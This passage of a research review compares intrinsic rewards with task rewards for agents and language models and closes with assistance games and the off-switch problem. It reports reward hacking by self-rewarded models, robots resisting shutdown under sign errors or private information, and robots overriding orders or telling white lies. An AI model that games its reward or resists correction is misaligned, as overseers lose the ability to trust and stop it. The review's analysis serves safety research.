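Minecraft has been a recurring test of these ideas. In 2020, Hafner hoped to see an agent survive in the game on intrinsic motivation alone. Finding a diamond there takes a long series of steps, from chopping wood to making an iron pickaxe, and the game doesn't set it as a goal.

His agents have since found diamonds, but with task rewards. DreamerV3 received a reward for each of 12 milestones, such as making a furnace. These rewards are much sparser than typical shaping rewards, and the agent worked out for itself how to get from one milestone to the next, but they still guided it towards diamonds. Dreamer 4 had recordings of human play and an ordered list of about 20 tasks to guide it. Both agents achieved a great deal with limited guidance, but neither is a test of what curiosity could do by itself.

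Matusch and colleagues did try a much easier Minecraft task without rewards, collecting wood. Over 12 million frames, an agent driven only by novelty earned 0.0013 points per step, while random actions and an agent trained on the task reward each earned 0.0012. Since even the task reward made no difference in that time, the experiment was too short to show much about either approach.

Craftax is a simpler, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, so Keller and colleagues' 51 percent may be the better guide. It suggests that curiosity can lead an agent to discover a good part of such a game. But it doesn't show whether a curious agent would ever reach a diamond, and after finding a few, the agent would have little reason to look for more.

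### Active inference agents

Active inference replaces the task reward with a preferred outcome, so its benchmarks test a different way of stating the goal. In *Contrastive Active Inference* (2021), Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt gave their agent an image of the outcome it should reach. Earlier active inference agents had to predict every pixel, which made them slow and easily distracted by the background. This one only learned which images and internal states belonged together. It nearly matched reinforcement learning agents that had hand-designed rewards, and it coped better with distracting backgrounds.

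It is easier to give a household robot a photograph of a tidy room than a reward formula, but the photograph still specifies the task and can specify unnecessary details. A robot that tries to reproduce the photograph may try to return every cushion to its original position.

AXIOM, released in 2025 by the company Verses AI, learns games by describing the screen as a set of moving objects. Its developers tested it on Gameworld 10k, their own benchmark of ten simple games, each played for only 10,000 steps. It learned faster than DreamerV3 with a much smaller model, but games made of a few coloured shapes suit an agent with built-in assumptions about objects. AXIOM also learned to predict each game's reward and chose actions to maximise expected reward plus information gain. The comparison therefore supports its world model but provides little evidence on whether an agent can do without a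 task reward.

### Do these agents behave like people?

Task scores may be the wrong measure for an objective meant to explain general behaviour. Matusch and colleagues instead asked whether agents that score highly on intrinsic objectives behave like human players.

"Evaluating Agents without Rewards" studied seven kinds of agent in three Atari games and five of them in Minecraft, a total of 26 combinations and more than 2 billion steps. Some agents were trained on task rewards, some on curiosity and some on both, while one acted at random and one did nothing. The researchers shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They then measured human similarity as the number of different images that both the agent and the human players had seen, divided by the number that either had seen.

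The table shows each quantity's correlation with the task reward and with human similarity. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

| Quantity | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy of the images seen | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

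Agents that saw a wide variety of images tended to see more of what people saw, and the variety of images was a better guide to how closely an agent resembled human players than its score was. Matusch and colleagues conclude that intrinsic objectives may be more useful than task rewards for designing agents that behave like human players.

The evidence is suggestive, but the measure is crude because it compares where players went and ignores what they did there. Even for the most humanlike agent, only about 3.5 percent of the combined set of agent and human images appeared in both, and in Minecraft the overlap was almost zero. The human recordings were short, and nobody knows exactly what instructions the players received. If they were free to wander, a wandering agent would resemble them more than one trying to win.

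Entropy and information gain were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.95. Empowerment was less closely correlated with either, which gives some support to combining it with one of them.

### Do they behave like flies?

*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) made a more detailed comparison with fruit flies. An earlier experiment had recorded brain activity in nine flies as they walked in the dark on a small floating ball. About 8 to 15 seconds before a fly turned left or right, activity in one brain region predicted the direction correctly 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

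Kutscher and colleagues trained a simulated fly with each of 20 intrinsic objectives and no task reward. Ten times a second, the agent chose one of seven actions, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. After 50 million choices, the researchers put it on a virtual ball in the dark and recorded nine half-hour sessions to match the nine real flies.

Nine of the 20 objectives failed immediately because their agents either never turned or turned in only one direction. The best match was DIAYN, which rewards an agent for having distinguishable skills. Its internal activity correctly predicted future turns 82 percent of the time, more than in real flies. Predictions based only on earlier movements were right 60.5 percent of the time for real flies and 74.7 percent for DIAYN. In both cases, predictions from internal activity were about 1.1 times as accurate as those from movement.

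DIAYN also reproduced differences between individual flies. Some real flies prefer turning left and others right, and DIAYN's skills showed a similarly wide range of preferences. An untrained version of the same agent did not, so the variety came from learning. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that evolution may have spread different strategies across a population of flies, which together explore more than any single fly could.

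The experiment can't confirm this idea. The designers supplied the seven actions and copied the leg movements from real flies, so the objective only had to determine which action the agent chose. An agent that keeps one skill for a whole session will also have steady habits, which make its future turns easier to predict.

Resembling an animal and performing tasks well may also require different objectives. DIAYN, a skill-discovery method, matched the flies best, but skill discovery was among the weaker approaches in both large benchmarks. Different animals may also have different objectives. Keller and colleagues note that a signal tracking novelty over two timescales, much like the one in Never Give Up, has reproduced the exploration and brain activity of zebrafish.

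## Why has training on task rewards stayed ahead?

Curious agents can match task-trained ones at controlling a simulated body, but in Craftax the best of them scored only about half as much. This gap has several possible causes. It should shrink as computers improve if curious agents mainly need more computing power, but not if they mainly lack a preference among outcomes.

### Tests favour the agent that practised for them

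A task-trained agent practices the benchmark task throughout training, while a curious agent gets the task only at the end. This difference explains some of the gap in their scores. When the task changes, the curious agent can do better, as happened when the simulated walker had to run instead of stand.

An agent that scores low on one task may therefore have learned a lot. But the score is still a fair measure for someone who only needs that one task done, such as tidying a room.

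### Information is hard to measure

An agent can read off a task reward directly, but it has to estimate information quantities. Belikov explains that this is difficult for empowerment over several steps because the calculation requires the probability of a whole sequence of actions, which depends on everything the robot might see along the way. An exact answer would mean averaging over every possible course of events.

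One common shortcut, called InfoNCE, estimates the information by having a neural network pick the real outcome of a situation from N possible ones. The estimate is log N minus the network's error score. That score is never below zero, so the estimate can never exceed log N.

In the room with 100 switches, the robot's influence over ten steps is about 67 bits if it can see the result of every step. With 1,024 outcomes to choose from, the estimate cannot exceed 10 bits, so a room that offers 10 bits of influence and one that offers 67 would look the same to the robot.

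Different shortcuts can also reward different behaviour. Belikov imagines a dealer who stacks cards on a table while a robot waves left for each red card and right for each black one. Anyone can work out the robot's waves from the finished stack. After ten cards, one measure of influence therefore gives the robot 10 bits, although it only copied what it saw. A measure that is easier to compute gives it 0, which seems more sensible, but that measure is no longer mutual information and can be negative.

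These problems probably explain why empowerment and skill discovery did badly in Craftax, as Keller and colleagues suspect. They don't explain the whole gap, because plain prediction error also fell far short of the task reward, though it requires no estimate of mutual information and was among the better signals in Craftax.

### A moving reward and a large world

A task reward stays the same throughout training, but novelty wears off, so an agent rewarded for novelty may pursue rewards that have already shrunk. Planning with a world model reduces this problem. In the tests on simulated bodies, adding a world model roughly doubled the score of agents rewarded for model disagreement. The changing reward was therefore a serious handicap for older agents, but newer ones have overcome much of it.

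The size of the world is a harder problem to solve. On TalkRL, Hafner estimated that getting a diamond in Minecraft involves about 10 of the game's more than 500 items. An agent equally curious about all of them would spend about 2 percent of its time on the ones it needs. Hafner also mentioned a player who was trying to earn every achievement in the game and was about three-quarters of the way through after some 20 videos of six hours each.

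A task reward directs the agent to the relevant 2 percent. This would explain why curiosity is enough for a simulated walker, which has only its own body to learn about, but not for an agent in Craftax. Keller and colleagues also blame their world model's weak memory, and their experiments don't separate the two causes.

### Exploration breaks robots

Hafner pointed out that a partly trained humanoid robot will fall, break itself and perhaps damage its surroundings. Researchers also have to set up many different scenes and reset them after every attempt. Trial and error with a task reward has the same drawbacks, but they are worse for an agent that looks for unfamiliar situations.

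Dreamer 4 avoids the problem by learning from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without acting in the game until its final test. Because it collects no data of its own during training, it has no use for an exploration signal. Exploration could still be useful, because recordings leave gaps. When practicing inside its world model, Dreamer 4 made pickaxes out of types of rock that can't be used for them in the real game. No player in the recordings had tried those materials, so the world model had no evidence that they would fail.

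Hafner's team found that a few rounds of real experience helped correct such mistakes, though they left this out of the paper. Curiosity might be most useful here, for choosing a few informative experiments.

None of this explains the results in Craftax, where an agent can fall into lava a million times at no cost.

### Did the ideas come too early?

Hafner attributes the lead of task rewards to timing. In 2025 he said that researchers had abandoned many good ideas, including exploration, because the ideas had come "way too early" in the efficient order of development. He reasoned that each step from hand-written rules to supervised and then unsupervised learning needs more computing power, so autonomous exploration has to come later.

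This is plausible, but the prediction has no date, so disappointing results can always be dismissed as too early. Still, if scale is what exploration lacks, agents that explore first and learn the task later should catch up with agents trained on the task from the start as models grow, given the same total amount of experience. A gap that stayed the same from small models to very large ones would count against Hafner, as would a lasting advantage for agents that learn from recordings over agents that collect their own data.

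Keller and colleagues' sixfold gain in Craftax doesn't settle the matter, since it leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration.

### Language models are the largest test so far

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. At each step, its penalty is larger when it gave a lower probability to the token that came next. The same formula applies to recipes, proofs and computer programs. It has been very successful as a universal objective for learning from fixed data.

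Training on text covers only half of what Hafner wants, however, because the model doesn't choose what to read. People wrote the text for their own purposes, so it is already mostly about things that people care about. An agent exploring a house has to find out for itself that the contents of drawers matter more than the pattern of dust beneath them.

Developers then add rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Its score becomes the reward. Another method rewards answers that a computer can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as central to recent breakthroughs in reasoning, citing DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen3 series as examples.

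It is less clear how much of the ability comes from the reward. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that training on checkable answers makes a model more likely to be right on a single attempt, but doesn't increase the share of problems it can solve in many attempts. This suggests that most of the ability comes from prediction and that the reward makes it reliable, which is roughly the division Hafner has in mind. The evidence comes from models of 2025 or earlier.

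### Rewards that nobody writes task by task

A single task reward can cover many tasks, whereas a formula for clean dishes per minute covers only one. A reward model learned from human choices can score an answer to almost any request. The rule "1 if the answer matches, otherwise 0" works for every mathematics problem with a known answer. For programs, the reward can come from running tests, and a proof checker such as Lean can check any proof written in its language.

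He and colleagues describe methods that need even less human input. In Absolute Zero, a model learns to program from problems and reference solutions that the system generates, and the reward comes from running the code. Another system practises integration, where answers are hard to find but can be checked with a few numerical calculations.

Task rewards have also become more general, so the choice is no longer between one universal objective and thousands of hand-written ones. This removes much of the original reason for replacing task rewards, but they still require work. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* that experts have to write the solutions for mathematics problems, and that programming tasks need thorough tests. Household chores usually don't have expert-written solutions or tests.

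### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Zhao and colleagues tried to do without answers altogether. Their method, Intuitor, rewards a language model only for its own confidence, which they call self-certainty. At each token, they measure how far the model's prediction p is from U, the distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary an equal chance:

self-certainty = average over tokens of D(U‖p).

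Suppose the vocabulary has four words. A model that gives each a probability of 0.25 scores 0 bits. If it gives one word 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, it scores 0.62 bits, and if it gives one word 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it scores 2.99 bits. The score is the same whether the favoured word is right or wrong.

During training, the model writes seven answers to each problem. Training then makes the answers with above-average confidence more likely and the rest less likely. Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared Intuitor with two other rewards. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics and two programming tests.

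| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Own confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding a model for confidence, which contains no information about correctness, worked almost as well in mathematics as rewarding it for correct answers. It worked better in programming, which the model hadn't trained on.

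Results from a smaller model suggest that some of the gain came from learning to present what the model already knew. Before training, it often produced repetitive nonsense and solved 0.2 percent of the GSM8K problems. After Intuitor, it solved 71.1 percent. It is unlikely to have learned to do the sums from its own confidence. In experiments with such methods, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that most of the early improvement came from following instructions better, and reasoning improved only a little.

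### Rewarding agreement

TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) rewards agreement among a model's answers instead of confidence. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues had a model answer each test question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. Answers that matched it received a reward of 1, and all others received 0. The model then trained on those rewards without access to the real answers.

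This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. Its average across four tests rose from 31.1 to 54.9, though the model did slightly worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Early in training, the most common answer on AIME was right only 37 percent of the time, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 15, and out of ten attempts, two give 12, one gives 15 and the other seven all give different wrong answers. Because 12 is the most common answer, the two attempts that gave it wrongly earn 1 and the one that gave 15 wrongly earns 0. The other seven correctly earn 0, so seven of the ten rewards are right.

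The 92 percent is less reassuring than it sounds. In this example, the only answer that training encourages is a wrong one.

Zuo and colleagues also found that the method depends on what the model already knows. When they trained a smaller model separately on easy and hard problems, its score rose by 45 points on the easiest and 17 on the hardest. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the most common answer is not always correct, especially on complex problems, and argues that voting discards other information in the model's answers.

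### How agreement can replace correctness

He and colleagues worked out what repeated voting does to a single problem. Let p be the share of attempts that give the most common answer. If each round of training continued until it had fully adapted to its reward, the new share would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / [p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p],

where β sets how strongly the training resists change. Suppose β is 1, and at first 40 percent of attempts say 12 while 35 percent give the correct answer, 15. The share saying 12 grows to 64 percent, then 83, then 93. After those three rounds, only about 4 percent still say 15. Had 12 been the correct answer, the training would have been exactly the same.

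Real training moves only part of the way in each round. But He and colleagues prove that if the most common answer stays the same and its share keeps rising, the model eventually gives that answer every time. They extend the analysis to rewards based on confidence and call the shared effect sharpening, because training makes the answers the model already favored more likely.

In one test, a model was trained separately on each of 25 problems with a confidence reward. Its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, the model only became more certain.

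This seems to conflict with TTRL, where one model's average score rose to more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial vote. But the proof treats each problem separately, and training on one problem can change how a model handles another. When He and colleagues trained a model on six problems for which it mostly rewarded wrong answers, its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. They argue that sharpening helps wherever the model is already more confident in the right answer, even if its answers to the training problems get worse.

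### Gains that don't last

Longer training on intrinsic rewards usually reverses the early gains. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that a model rewarded for agreeing with itself at first did about as well as one trained on correct answers. Later it favored consistency over correctness and risked collapse. Zhang and colleagues trained several models on confidence rewards, using much the same set-up as Intuitor. Most improved for about 20 steps and then declined, in some cases below their starting point. They also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark where a model reconsiders. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little even at first.

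He et al. tested five self-generated rewards and saw the same rise and fall in performance with all of them, though the models failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers the total. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Intuitor's confidence measure and majority voting took the longest to fail. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

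Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. This is probably because a model can become certain about a few problems without changing much in general. TTRL works with similarly small sets of problems, so it is one of the safer uses of these rewards. But needing such small sets is a severe limit on an objective that is supposed to replace human supervision on a large scale.

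Zhao and colleagues had hoped to prevent such failures by measuring confidence with the latest version of the model. When they used a fixed copy of the original model instead, training broke down after about 100 steps. The model being trained had learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its confidence score. Updating the scorer prevented this in their experiments, but it also means that the scoring standard can change as the model changes. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes later runs in which Intuitor kept increasing the confidence of two models while their accuracy on a mathematics test fell to zero.

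Lu and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a better signal can postpone the decline. Their method, SIF, sorts each answer's tokens by confidence and compares answers at several levels, from the most certain tokens to the least. An answer earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the others. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on 12 mathematics and science tests.

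| Model | Before training | Intuitor | SIF | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

SIF beat training on correct answers for two of the three models, even though its scores come from the end of training and the others come from each method's best point. So a self-generated reward can beat a task reward over a limited run. But all three models are small, and although SIF reduces the late decline, there is no proof that it prevents it. There is also no good way to tell in advance when such a reward can be trusted. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a formal account of when labels that a model makes for itself are reliable.

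### Evidence from outside the model

These failures are weaker evidence against curiosity than they seem. A curious agent looks for observations it can't yet predict, but a model rewarded for confidence can become more certain without observing anything new, rather like the robot that sits in the dark because darkness is predictable.

He and colleagues conclude that a lasting signal has to come from outside the model. A compiler or proof checker applies the same standard as the model improves, whereas the model's confidence changes with the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to TTRL. Without a check, a popular wrong answer is rewarded and gains votes in every round. Checking answers with an outside tool can correct the vote.

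Sometimes the model can do the checking itself. He and colleagues trained small models on a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and had each model judge its own solutions. This worked much better than rewarding confidence. Around step 200, the model's judgements became less accurate as it began to exploit its own leniency, but they then recovered while its solutions kept improving. The reward was internal in the sense that the model produced it, but it was still a task reward, because the researchers had written a prompt asking the model to check solutions against the puzzle's rules.

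Another method in He and colleagues' survey comes closer to Hafner's idea. The model writes reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary text, and its reward is the amount of information the reasoning provides about that token. The same formula works for any text, and checking predictions against the real text limits how much reward the model can get for being confidently wrong. But this method rewards the model only for predicting what somebody wrote, which may not be what a user wants it to do.

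## Is an agent safer if it treats human preferences as evidence?

Some researchers want to build agents that start out unsure of people's goals and look for evidence about them.

A belief about what a person wants is different from a preference prior in active inference. A preference prior of 0.9 for a tidy floor is itself a goal, whereas a robot that is 90 percent sure its owner wants a tidy floor should revise that belief if she objects.

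### A game with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a game, which researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

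A robot that sees a person make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for her, not to want coffee itself. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the three principles behind assistance games, which model this kind of robot. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it doesn't know at first what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

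Because the reward is shared, the person has a reason to teach the robot her preferences. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, she would make two paperclips if she were working alone. A robot that started with every θ equally likely and assumes she is doing what she likes best would estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, for a total value of 1.04 + 46.8 = 47.84. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot interprets this as a sign that she has no strong preference, it makes 50 of each. The total is then 51, because she gives up 0.04 in her own round and gains 3.2 in the robot's.

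### A stated reward as a clue

Writing a reward function is also a kind of behaviour, so a robot can treat the result as evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer picks a reward that works well in the environments she has in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training).

A higher β means the robot assumes she is better at writing rewards. The robot then inverts this formula with Bayes' rule to get the probability of each possible true reward.

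Suppose a designer tests a tidying robot in homes without wet paint, and her reward doesn't mention paint. A robot that takes the reward literally will walk through wet paint if that is the shortest route. But a reward with a heavy penalty for walking through paint would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so leaving it out is no evidence that she doesn't mind the robot doing so.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the paint. Suppose the robot considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely values for crossing the paint, and the shortcut saves time worth 4. Crossing then has an expected reward of 0 + 4 = 4, so a robot that maximises expected reward still crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have their robot plan for the worst plausible reward instead. Crossing then scores −10 + 4 = −6, so the robot goes around.

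*Inverse Reward Design* tested this in a grid world where the designer had planned for dirt and grass, but 5 percent of the test map was lava. Robots that inferred the intended reward entered the lava much less often than robots that took the stated reward literally, even though they had no lava detector. Both did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robots. The others had to infer the intended reward from behaviour planned on the labelled map, which made it harder to tell what they should be unsure about.

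The same reasoning might have helped with the CoastRunners boat. If winning and scoring always go together on the designer's test courses, a reward for points is as much evidence that she wants the boat to win as that she wants it to score. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, a 2018 follow-up, presents a method that lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and combines the rewards as separate pieces of evidence. The engineer of the dish-washing robot could write one reward for a home and another for a canteen, without finding weights that suit both.

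A robot that plans for the worst avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that a robot will use its uncertainty better by asking the designer.

### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot that is unsure of its goal would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action, such as throwing out a pile of newspapers. It can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

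Suppose the action is worth +1 to her with probability p and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e.

When p is above one half, waiting is the best choice only if p − e is greater than 2p − 1, which means e must be below 1 − p.

| Robot's confidence, p | Value of acting | Value of waiting if e = 0.05 | Waiting wins if e is below |
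| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

A robot that is 60 percent confident should defer even to someone who is wrong a third of the time. At 99 percent confidence, it should ignore anyone who is wrong more than once in a hundred decisions. Each time the robot sees its owner put away a sock, it becomes more confident about what she wants, so it has less reason to defer to her as it gains experience, even if her judgement stays just as good.

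Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version. A robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and it gains if it thinks its action might be good or bad. A robot that is certain of a person's preferences has no reason to defer unless that person is perfectly rational. They give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

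As the toddler example shows, less deference is sometimes better. If the robot is right 99 percent of the time, its owner is better off when it acts without waiting for approval. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot with a good model of their preferences can serve them better by sometimes disobeying. The danger is unjustified confidence. A robot that believes it is right 99 percent of the time, but is right only 60 percent, will act and earn 0.2 on average when it could have earned 0.55 by waiting.

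Whether the robot should wait also depends on the stakes. Suppose the 99 percent confident robot gains 1 if it is right but loses L if it is wrong, and the person errs 5 percent of the time. Waiting is better if L is above about 5.2. Such a robot might throw out newspapers without asking, but it would check before throwing out a passport that had almost certainly expired.

Designers can't solve the problem by keeping the robot permanently unsure. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

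Even well-judged uncertainty may not make a robot safe if it and the person see different things. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead a robot to resist shutdown even when it shares the person's goals. If only the robot can see that a pan is about to catch fire, her order to stop is weak evidence that she would want it to stop if she knew about the danger. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot in an assistance game will obey under four conditions. Two of them are that the robot knows what the person observes and that she never requests an unnecessary shutdown, and neither is guaranteed in a real home.

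### An assistant in Minecraft

Most earlier experiments with assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a Minecraft-like world. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Placing or removing a block correctly adds 1 to the reward that the person and assistant share, and a mistake subtracts 1.

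A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of its early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. Its neural network predicts the plan and the person's next move, and a search procedure based on AlphaZero's uses these predictions to choose an action. The table shows the results with a simulated person.

| Assistant | Actions by the person | Share of the goal built by the assistant |
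| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it built walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

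The experiment shows that an assistant can be useful while unsure of a complicated goal, but it didn't test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. Training also depended on a collection of house plans, which the training program used to score every block.

For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest replacing the plans with written descriptions of tasks. One model would play the user and another, which could read the description, would judge the result. An assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, but it could still gain by fooling the judge, whose score is a task reward.

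### Active inference versions

*Possible principles for aligned structure learning agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) proposes that robots learn people's models of the world. In active inference, a person's model contains her preferences, so a robot that learned it would know what she wants. The paper defines her well-being as log P(d), where P(d) is the probability her model assigns to what she experiences, and harm as its negative. If she expects a tidy floor with probability 0.9, a tidy floor harms her by 0.15 bits and an untidy one by 3.32 bits.

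Da Costa and colleagues sketch how a robot could follow Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm. The robot would prefer low harm to high harm and choose plans by their expected free energy. Since expected free energy also penalises ambiguity, a robot that was unsure whether a person wanted her desk tidied would have a reason to ask. The robot would learn to obey orders because disobedience usually causes harm as they define it.

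The robot would also override a person's explicit order if it calculated that she would be better off. Da Costa and colleagues therefore recommend restricting such robots until they understand what benefits people better than people do. They add that an agent can use its understanding of others to manipulate them, and that even a benevolent agent might tell white lies.

A more basic problem is that the definition doesn't separate what people expect from what they want. Someone who has lived with a messy family for years may expect a mess with 90 percent probability. Under the definition, a messy room is good for her and a tidy one harms her, even if she wants it tidy.

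The neuroscientist Jeff Beck has proposed a more cautious use of human behaviour. In an area where people make acceptable decisions, designers would record what people do and what results. They would then train a robot to match the whole distribution of actions and outcomes. To improve the outcomes, they would shift the outcome distribution slightly and retrain the robot, keeping the action distribution the same. The robot might then tidy up on 80 percent of evenings instead of 70, but only by doing the sorts of things people do.

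The KL divergence penalises drastic shortcuts. Suppose people throw away someone else's belongings on one evening in 1,000. If a robot did so on one evening in ten, its divergence from their behaviour would be 0.53 bits. The divergence would be infinite if people never did it.

A robot in an assistance game treats human behaviour as evidence, so it can recognise a dropped plate as an accident, whereas a robot that matches people perfectly will drop plates as often as they do. Recordings of people also leave out most of the thinking behind their actions and offer little guidance for a task that nobody has done before. Beck accepts that human-like actions may not achieve some outcomes, so he suggests small steps.

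Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, doubts that today's AI systems can value anything. Kiefer argues that living things draw their motivation from random fluctuations in their own bodies, and that digital computers are built to suppress such fluctuations. A program might therefore appear to share human values without having any, and people could not trust it to behave well in new situations. Kiefer proposes using hardware in which physical noise is part of the agent's reasoning.

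By this standard, as Kiefer acknowledges, plankton are deeply aligned with human beings. Agreement on specific values would take more, and a household robot needs that agreement above all. Kiefer also values an agent's freedom to change its own goals, but this may not benefit people who rely on a robot to keep serving their goals.

### When the model of human error is wrong

All these methods must assume something about how people's actions relate to their preferences, and a wrong assumption can remove the agent's incentive to defer. For example, a robot that is 90 percent confident in its action and thinks its owner errs 20 percent of the time will act without waiting for her. If she actually errs only 5 percent of the time, waiting would be better.

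An error in the robot's formula for rewards can be much worse. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an action worth 2 − 52θ to a person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ. When θ is 1, the person loses 50 from the action, but the faulty robot values it at 54. Because the robot values the action above shutting down for either value of θ, nothing the person says can change its decision. The loss of 50 happens in 5 percent of cases, so the average loss is 2.5, more than the 2 she can gain at best.

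The usual reply is that designers can check a model of human behaviour against data, and the Minecraft experiment supports this. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated players with real people. Two of them, built on the assumption that people play almost perfectly, finished 96 and 97 percent of a house within five minutes, while real people finished 42 percent. A model that combined planning with imitation, trained on only 18 recordings of five people, finished 44 percent and predicted individual moves far better.

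That check worked partly because the researchers had given each player the plan. Since they knew the goal, they could tell which moves were mistakes. In ordinary life, a robot has to work out people's goals and their mistakes at the same time.

### Preferences that behaviour cannot reveal

Suppose the owner leaves her socks on the floor every night. She may want them in the basket but be too tired to put them there, or she may like them on the floor. She could even want them in the basket but always do the opposite of what she wants.

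In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this problem is general. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching a person for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the robot can predict everything she will do.

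Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity either. Reversing both the reward and the planner produces exactly the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the length of the explanation. Some absurd explanations are also among the shortest, such as the theory that she wants whatever she does. The true explanation is probably longer, since it has to describe all her biases.

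The problem also undermines the off switch. If the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to err 5 percent or 95 percent of the time, it expects her to err half the time. Waiting is then worth p − 0.5, half as much as acting whenever p is above one half. The robot learns nothing from her decision, so it has no reason to wait for it. Asking what she wants doesn't help, because her answer is also behaviour that the robot has to interpret.

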